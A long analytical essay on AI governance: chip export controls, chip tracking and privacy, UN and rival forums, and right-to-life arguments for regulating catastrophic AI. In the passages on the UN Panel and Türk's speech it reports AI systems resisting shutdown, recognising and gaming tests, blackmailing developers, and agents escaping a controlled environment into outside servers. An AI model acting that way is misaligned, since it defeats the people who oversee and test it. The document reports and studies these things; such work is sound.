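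A shared human rights code may have made allies more comfortable cooperating on export controls, but there is little sign that it persuaded any government to restrict chips. In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which led to a voluntary code of conduct in March 2023. The 25 governments that backed it agreed to consider human rights when reviewing exports that could be misused for serious abuses. They included Japan and the Netherlands, the two countries whose help mattered most for controls on chipmaking machines. But the Dutch government had announced its own restrictions on those machines three weeks earlier, citing national and international security.

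The EU put human rights into binding trade law with Regulation 2021/821. Under Article 5, an exporter of an unlisted cyber-surveillance product needs permission if the authorities say the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authorities. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance products as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications. A program for secretly reading phones fits the definition, but a general-purpose AI chip does not, even if a security service later uses it for spying.

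### What drove American policy in 2025 and 2026

President Biden's administration issued its broadest chip rule in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted the world into tiers with different access to American chips. It also controlled model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that these controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They were the most interesting part of the rule for catastrophic risk because they restricted the dangerous model itself rather than the equipment used to make it.

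The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Many of those countries objected to their limited access to chips. Their objection resembles a claim to share in technology, but they made it mostly as customers and allies.

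American policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US export limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In December, President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

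The January 2026 rule put that decision into effect. It presents the change as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and does not mention human rights. By 11 May the Bureau had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described by Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The technology company Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000. If Tencent had received that number of H200s and run them together at 40 per cent of their top speed, it could have trained the model in the example in a week:

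3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (150,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 606,000 seconds, or 7 days

Officials approved enough computing power for many such models, although Nvidia said that it had made only limited shipments and later stopped them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the head of the Bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster. If that is right, the officials responsible for identifying dangerous buyers were also under pressure to serve commercial policy.

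The next reversal came in 2026, when American officials were already investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese firms over the internet, had diverted restricted chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

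Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls this the first policy response to the scandal. Officials are unlikely to have written such a detailed rule in a few days, so the scandal probably explains its timing better than its content. Rivalry within the government also contributed. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed, and the Bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

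Bessent considered the remaining restrictions sufficient, but Congress wanted more. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, had already described the plan to include the bills, so they did not originate in the scandal. The scandal may, however, have won over the last important holdout, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

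Trade, revenue and rivalry with China explain this sequence of changes better than fear of catastrophe, which had little more influence than human rights did. The November rule cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but the danger that AI could help build such weapons was just as real in January, when the same administration relaxed its controls.

One exception in the November rule shows how much its purpose differs from that of human rights law. Data centres need no licence to supply Chinese companies with computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. The rule exempts these systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Yet human rights campaigners often worry about them because they profile people and influence what they read.

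### Chip monitoring and privacy

A seller can check a buyer at the time of sale, but the chips may later be moved or used by someone else. Enforcement therefore pushes governments to monitor chips and customers for as long as the chips are in use, which conflicts more directly with human rights. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. Governments may monitor for a legitimate purpose, such as preventing mass death, but they should have a clear legal basis and collect no more data than they need.

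The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to do this: inspecting the site, relying on the company's word, and having the chip send a signal. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster says its representatives never put it in writing.

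A location signal can reveal very little about people if engineers design it well. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive early, unless someone has copied the secret code that identifies the chip. This would be enough to tell that a chip sold to a data centre in Ireland was no longer in Europe, without revealing which building it was in. The method works less well near borders, because 1,000 kilometres from Singapore takes in much of Malaysia and Indonesia. It would be more intrusive if lawmakers extended it to chips in personal computers, whose location is often also that of their owner.

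Location tracking would not have revealed the kind of access that worried officials about Megaspeed, because a customer in China can use a chip remotely while it stays in Singapore. To find such customers, governments need to know who is renting the chips.

The November rule limits the intrusion by applying only above a total performance score of 12 million. For H200s that comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips.

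Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H200s would take slightly more than a year to reach 10^25 operations. No private person rents that much for ordinary purposes, so the data centre can leave small users alone. The January rule has no such minimum. An exporter must list every intended remote user that is based, or has a parent company based, in any of eight places, including China, Iran, Russia and Belarus. An exporter could therefore have to name a small research group in Minsk to the US government. The Chinese data centre would have the same details, and the Chinese authorities could ask for them, although China's rules on real names online may already give them much of this information.

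Raising the minimum protects more people but makes evasion easier. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of five unconnected data centres and have 3,500 without exceeding the minimum at any of them. The rule adds together data centres that are linked and work as a unit, so this method would be hard to use for one large training run. It would still be useful for many smaller experiments or for running a finished model. Providers would have to pool their customer records to detect it, and a shared register of who rents computing power would threaten privacy much more than one company's files.

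Monitoring what customers do with the chips goes further still. Cloud companies already measure use to bill customers, and reporting the total would reveal a large training run without exposing anyone's data. But the total cannot show whether a customer is training a translation model or one that designs pathogens. To find out, someone would have to look at the code or the training data and, once the model is in use, at people's questions to it, which may concern illness, politics or legal trouble.

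One technical approach is for the chip to produce a sealed record of how many operations it performed and for which job, so that an inspector could verify the total without seeing the content. Another is to run an agreed test on the finished model inside a protected computer and release only the result. Both depend on hardware that can resist a very determined attacker, such as a state with physical possession of the chips. Neither would detect a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

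Legal safeguards can address some problems that engineers cannot. A law could forbid officials to use customer records for anything except export enforcement, require them to delete the records after a fixed period, and let an independent body hear complaints. But most of the people concerned would be foreigners outside the United States, with little influence over its laws. The January rule took effect on the day it was published, without prior public consultation, as American export law allows. The Bureau invited comments on the November rule only after it took effect. Within the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation would give individual customers more protection, but it does not protect companies, which rent most of the computing power at issue.

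### Claims to share in science and development

Refusing chips to a country can also keep its people from the benefits of AI. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. The UN General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development proclaims a broader right to take part in and benefit from development. Both have little legal force against American chip controls. The United States signed the covenant but never ratified it, and it cast the only vote against the declaration, which is not binding. The covenant also allows limits that promote the general welfare, and preventing a pandemic would surely qualify.

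The uneven effect of some limits is harder to justify. Under the November rule, a university in Brazil can receive advanced chips only under a licence, while the Brazilian branch of an American company can receive them without one if the exporter files certain reports. The Bureau's reason is the risk of diversion to China, which American ownership may reduce. But the licence would be required even if the university had never dealt with a Chinese company and would use the chips to study tropical disease.

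China's government has the resources to argue loudly against chip controls on the basis of the right to science, but Chow reports that Beijing attacked the new chip bills as a threat to global supply chains, which is an argument about trade. A claim based on the right to science would be stronger coming from a patient or a researcher than from a government, and if Beijing made one, it would invite questions about what it does with the chips.

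A government could reduce the harm by exempting small orders, giving approved researchers remote access to computers that stay in a trusted country, or attaching a duty to share benefits to any treaty that limits training. Some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed include benefit-sharing of this kind. Remote access is the easiest remedy to provide but the least secure for those who receive it, because a foreign government can withdraw it overnight and whoever runs the computers may be able to see the research. Countries that want their own AI industry would not regard it as a substitute for chips.

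These objections could affect catastrophic risk in the long run. A compute treaty needs many countries to accept inspections, and governments that see chip controls mainly as a way to preserve an American lead will be less likely to believe that the next limit is for everyone's safety.

### One set of officials, two purposes

The United States made its main export control decisions alone, under its own law, rather than through a human rights forum or a safety forum. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the established international body for controls on civilian goods with military uses, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so it was unlikely to act quickly on chips. The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative did not offer a way to avoid stricter rules, because its code was voluntary and left every binding control in place.

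The Entity List covers almost any product but only for named buyers, while chip rules cover a few products for everyone in a country, so the two overlap only partly. A surveillance company buying an H200 could fall under both, and the Bureau can consider both in one application.

The same staff handle human rights listings and the search for dangerous buyers, so the listings could in principle take time from that search. The record contains no evidence that this happened on any scale. The Bureau listed 28 organisations in a single rule in 2019, whereas it expected its new H200 policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications every year. Nvidia said review and licensing for its H200 sales took more than six months. If officials had too little time for the most dangerous cases, commercial applications are a more likely cause than human rights listings.

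The two purposes have also strengthened each other in one way. The January rule bars anyone on the Entity List from buying H200s or using them remotely. Two of the companies listed over Xinjiang, SenseTime and iFlytek, later developed large language models. As long as they remain on the list, a decision made because of surveillance also denies them computing power they could use to train frontier models, whatever risk those models might pose.

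The same link means that one loophole can weaken both purposes. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. About a month later the administration agreed to suspend the extension as part of a trade truce with China, and the Bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the suspension into effect until 9 November 2026, with the possibility of renewal. This reopened the subsidiary route for companies listed over weapons and for those listed over human rights.

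## The United Nations and its rival forums

The United States can impose chip controls alone and at once. The United Nations is slower because all 193 member states may take part in its work on AI, and weaker because almost nothing they agree there is binding. Since 2024, its members have addressed human rights and safety in the same resolutions. Meanwhile, several governments have started their own forums, most of which give less space to rights. If rights language deters governments from working together on AI, that should be visible in which forums they join.

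### Who decides what

The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, can recommend policies and create UN bodies, but it cannot impose rules for AI on governments. In March 2024 it adopted its first general resolution on AI, *Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems for Sustainable Development*. The United States drafted the text, which does not cover military AI. In it, the Assembly asks governments not to use AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on capacity building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. No state asked for a vote on either resolution. Agreement was easy because neither obliges a government to do anything.

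The Human Rights Council has 47 elected members. It debates abuses and can order investigations, but it cannot bind states, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out. The High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, heads a separate office that advises governments and publicly criticises them. In June 2026 the office published a study of what human rights law requires of states at every stage of an AI system's life. According to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026), the study centres on due diligence, meaning that an organisation looks for harm to people's rights and acts on what it finds. The study goes further than the Council of Europe's convention because it covers training, but governments can reject the office's reading of the law.

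UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has the oldest worldwide text on AI ethics. Its 193 members adopted the voluntary Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, when the United States was not a member. The Recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and says that people should not, as a rule, leave life and death decisions to AI systems.

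Only the Security Council can issue orders that bind every member state, and China, Russia and the United States can each veto them.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly, again without a vote, created two bodies that deal only with AI. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their mandate.

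The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its co-chairs write a summary, but participants do not sign an agreement.

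The resolution does not mention catastrophe, loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. But the Panel's remit covers AI's risks in general, and the Dialogue's seven topics include safe and secure systems, human rights, and human oversight. Both bodies can therefore take up extreme risk if their members want to.

Military AI is outside the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the exclusion became firmer as governments negotiated. The United Nations' second draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third draft limited the resolution itself to the non-military domain. The fourth, dated 17 July, extended that limit to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The drafts do not show who asked for these changes.

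Governments discuss military AI separately, under the UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which leaves out civilian AI. However, the same frontier model can have both civilian and military uses. If a company sold a model to hospitals and to an army, the Panel could report that the model sometimes resists being shut down, but it could not study what might happen once the army connected the model to its weapons. Diplomats in the military talks could study that, but they could not cover the model's civilian development.

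### What the two bodies did in 2026

In a preliminary report published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that AI's capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that the gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and it cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a dangerous model might pass by behaving well during the test.

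The Panel put these warnings in the same report as sexual deepfakes, child abuse images, discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies. Work on all of these problems is weakened because developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The Panel also found that the dozens of instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI are fragmented, and that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Rights advocates need to answer this criticism, because a government cannot weigh the burdens of a rights rule against its benefits if nobody has measured the benefits.

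The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The experts plan shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments before their next annual report. None of these is specifically about weapons or loss of control, so the briefs may give extreme risk less attention than the main report did.

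Secretary-General António Guterres was less reserved than the co-chairs. At the report's launch he told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The first Dialogue opened in Geneva a few days later, on 6 July. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe AI, and human rights with human oversight. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most others put safety first. At the Dialogue, as at the AI summits, development was the main issue competing with safety for governments' attention.

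Time was certainly short. If the two days gave twelve hours of meetings and each member state spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take

193 × 3 = 579 minutes,

or nearly ten hours, and leave little more than two for everyone else. Some participants in a later expert discussion saw the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. After that it ends unless the General Assembly renews it.

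### Türk's speech and the red lines campaign

In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, *HRC 63*, the UN's most senior human rights official, Türk (2026), agreed with people inside the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". Türk asked the countries that host AI developers, and those in their supply chains, to agree on red lines, limits that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. Türk also called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security among companies, and promised to write to the companies.

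Türk does not list red lines in the speech, but he gives one hint by calling an AI system "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, connects this remark partly to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents left a supposedly controlled environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The Next Web reports that Türk named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the UN's transcript contains no company names.

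Most of the half-hour speech concerned war, poverty, discrimination and repression, and only about a tenth was about AI. Türk's office also explained the danger in milder terms. *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (Michael West Media, 2026) reports that the office's concerns included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems. Such disruption could be serious without being catastrophic.

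Even so, the speech is good evidence that a rights institution can support safety rules. Unlike Access Now, the UN's rights chief took the fear of catastrophe seriously, and asked in the same passage for the red lines and for the study of AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment.

A human rights official may be poorly placed to ask for red lines, though. Michael West Media reports that Türk won a second term in July despite opposition from Russia and the United States. In the same speech, he criticised the United States over deaths in immigration custody, Russia over its war in Ukraine, and China over Xinjiang and Tibet. The United States and China have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading AI developers, and they could easily treat his request as one more complaint.

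Türk was taking up an idea that campaigners had brought to the UN a year before. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the General Assembly in September 2025. The signatories asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. Bengio and Ressa supported the Call before they became the Panel's co-chairs.

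The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments, but the campaign's website suggests some. They cover rights abuses, such as mass surveillance and AI systems that pass themselves off as people. They also cover extreme risks, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, help in building weapons of mass destruction, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that nobody can shut down. Türk's version is vaguer and has no deadline.

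A mixed list attracts more supporters, but it can also give more governments a reason to refuse. Imagine eight proposed red lines and two rival powers. One power rejects two of the lines, perhaps including the ban on mass surveillance, and the other rejects two different ones. Neither would sign all eight as a package, although both would accept

8 − 2 − 2 = 4

of them. Campaigners could keep a common platform and still let governments sign the lines one at a time. The cost is that the lines on surveillance might then wait for years, and human rights groups would have less reason to help with the others.

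The EU's AI Act already sets binding red lines, banning practices such as social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images. The Next Web notes that these bans all concern what people do with AI, and none limits a system's capabilities. There is no international agreement of the kind the Call requested, and the deadline the Call set is less than four weeks away.

### Forums outside the UN

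China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the first Dialogue opened. Eight more countries signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement.

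*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 countries in WAICO. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The 37 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out.

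WAICO's first priority is capacity building. It also plans to match countries that want AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes the aim as AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and does not mention human rights or catastrophe. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping spoke the next day of keeping AI secure and controllable, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. The training promise is much more specific than anything about safety.

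Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political condition for entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group that requires a commitment to democratic values. All three predictions have held up so far. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organisations.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Its declaration is not binding, and its purpose is not to address human rights or catastrophic risk.

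France and Britain have concentrated on safety. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

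Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, described a planned "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and India. A text that all its members accepted would therefore reach nearly every government with a frontier developer, but they would also be the hardest group to persuade.

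Between these two announcements, on 23 November, Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it. The only Dialogue before the one-year deadline is in May, and its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priorities, which is far less than a framework with oversight.

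| Forum | Members | Notable absentees | Binding force | Human rights | Extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Dialogue | 40 experts; all 193 UN states | None, but the US sent working-level officials | None | A named topic | Not named in the mandate, but in the Panel's first report |
| Human Rights Council | 47 elected states | United States, Russia | None | Its main purpose | Türk's speech, but no agreed limits |
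| UNESCO recommendation | 193 states in 2021 | United States, at the time | None | Central | Only through human oversight |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | China | Binding once in force | Central | Only through general duties on risk |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | United States, EU, Britain, Japan | A treaty that sets up an organisation | Not in China's official summary | General promises of safety |
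| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | China | None | Not its purpose | Not its purpose |
| Paris Call | 6 countries, 10 companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | None | Not among the main promises | Testing and alerts, but no limits |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 | Not yet known | Not yet agreed | Not among the four planned subjects | Human control and independent checks |

### Why governments stay away

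A forum's use of rights language does not predict well which countries will join it. China and Russia took part in creating the Dialogue, where human rights are a named topic, and neither asked for a vote on the resolution. The United States stayed out of the Paris Call and WAICO, which have much less to do with rights. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed up to WAICO in July. Smaller countries seem to join forums where they can, and a country can want training courses from China without objecting to other countries' views on privacy.

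Human rights may still affect which forums a government puts its effort into. SESEC interprets WAICO as the result of China's attempt to build an alternative to existing rules instead of accepting them. This resembles regime shifting, because a large development organisation could change what developing countries ask for at the UN. But China had no binding human rights obligation on AI to escape, since it has not joined the Council of Europe's convention. China's foreign ministry also presents WAICO as support for the UN, and Guterres attended the signing.

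Dislike of outside control explains more of the American position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Binding duties alone cannot explain its absences, because the Paris Call, which several American companies signed, has none. Rivalry with China fits better, since neither country has joined a forum that the other leads, and in the table they take part together only in UN bodies. Both also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). The cases are few and governments seldom give their full reasons, but there is no clear example of a state that left a safety forum because human rights were added to it.

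Britain's choice of forum could delay safety law at home. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. This order has some merit, because developers can move and, without common rules, could play one country off against another. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, so Britain would be delaying a binding law to wait for a voluntary text that the United States or China could block.

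### Repeated work and scarce resources

These forums duplicate one another's studies, promises and meetings. None makes a company file the same report twice, because hardly any of them imposes a duty. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and Tanner and colleagues note that the two reports cover many of the same issues, including biosecurity and job losses. The UN version adds members from every region and a presentation to all governments, which is worth the extra work if it reaches ministries that ignored the first report. The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact both deal with incidents and outside checks. WAICO, the Dialogue and a new commission of political leaders and technology executives all work on access to AI for poorer countries. Most of the duplication is therefore among safety forums or among development forums.

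Meetings cost small delegations the most. In the week of 6 July, the Dialogue took two days, the AI for Good summit four and a UN forum on the information society five, all in Geneva:

2 + 4 + 5 = 11 days of meetings in 5 working days.

A ministry with one AI specialist would have missed more than half of them. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Merging two of the three events could have freed days, while removing the Dialogue's human rights session would have freed a few hours.

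Work on AI risk and work on human rights could compete for UN money. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary donations. Unless donors pay, any staff who work for the Panel must come from other UN work. Türk warned in September that chronic underfunding and a shortage of cash were endangering the committees that monitor human rights treaties. If UN managers took staff from those committees to support the Panel, work on AI risk would be crowding out work on human rights. There is no record that they did this, or that they moved anyone from AI safety to human rights.

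Some people are now active in both human rights and catastrophic risk. Türk supports red lines, and Ressa, best known for defending press freedom, co-chairs a panel that warns humans could lose control of AI. But no forum has produced a test or inspection method that both fields use. Independent verification is the obvious candidate for a shared method, since Türk, the red lines campaign and the British government all want some form of it. Inspectors with access to a company's models could look for deception and discrimination during the same visit, but no government has yet offered to pay for them or agreed to let them in.

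## The right to life as a duty to prevent catastrophe

Governments have not yet agreed on the red lines that Türk and others have called for. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that the right to life already requires states to regulate the most dangerous AI. If so, this right can be used to make AI safer without a new treaty.

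The argument has four steps:

1. The right to life gives states positive obligations to protect people, including from private companies.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. When a threat is serious or irreversible, a state may not delay action because scientists are uncertain.
3. Precaution is therefore part of the duty to protect life against very large but uncertain threats.
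4. AI may threaten human existence, and experts disagree about how likely this is.

The paper concludes that states must regulate AI now, but leaves open what the rules should contain. Druzin, one of its authors, had signed the public statement warning of extinction from AI, which readers may want to take into account. The same reasoning would apply to a disaster that killed millions, a risk that a judge might accept more readily than extinction.

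### The duty to protect life

The first step in the argument, that states have a duty to protect life, is the most secure. More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and Article 6 protects life. The fullest official interpretation of that article is *General comment No. 36* (2019) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the covenant. The Committee's general comments carry authority but do not bind states. In its view, states must protect life against "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies, and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. They must take reasonable preventive measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on them.

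Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, so any claim would have to be against the government that failed to control the company. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe, has applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters as well as to threats from people, so it would matter little whether a terrorist or an uncontrolled model caused the deaths.

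Two passages of the general comment are especially relevant to AI. In one, the UN Human Rights Committee takes the view that states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless their use has been shown to respect the right to life, which puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons.

In the other, the Committee tells states to take "all necessary measures" to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and to keep them from non-state groups. If a model could guide an amateur to a biological weapon, a government that let anyone download it would arguably be failing in this duty. Claimants could make this argument without relying on the precautionary principle, but the argument would not help them with claims about loss of control over AI.

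This passage is also contested. The Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* reports that several nuclear-armed states thought such weapons were outside the covenant's scope. The Committee also tied the duty to states' existing international obligations. During drafting, its chair reminded members that the comment was about the right to life and did not need to address every possible link with other subjects. A court could use the passage to support a claim about AI, but would find little in it about what AI rules should contain.

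### How certain must the danger be?

The European Court has used two different tests. One, from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Hardly anyone could meet this test for an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows when one might happen or who would be in most danger.

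The other test covers dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. According to Druzin and colleagues, the state must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of these activities and require operators to take practical precautions. Claimants don't have to show that the state knew in advance who would be harmed. This test suits a frontier AI laboratory much better, because the operator is known and the danger arises from its ordinary business.

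However, the hazards in those cases were well understood. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), experts had warned the authorities about a rubbish tip before a methane explosion there killed people. The danger from biological weapons is more like these hazards than loss of control over AI is, because scientists know what pathogens do.

In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Committee looked further ahead and considered a threat to islanders from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. Druzin and colleagues cite the case as a sign that a threat need not be imminent. But while the islanders won on other rights, they lost on the right to life, partly because the Committee thought Australia still had time to protect them. A government facing a claim about AI could also argue that it still had time, unless the claimants had evidence that the danger was only a year or two away.

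### Is precaution a general principle of law?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

Legal authorities disagree about whether precaution has become a general principle of law, as Druzin and colleagues show in their own footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. But in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Agreements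 on chemicals and biotechnology also use precaution to protect human health.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, called precaution "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence", as quoted by the legal site Völkerrechtsblog. A state falls short of that obligation if it ignores plausible signs of risk, and the Court expects more care when the harm is more likely or more serious.

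This supports the argument, with two reservations. The duty was to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules rather than as a separate duty to regulate every uncertain danger.

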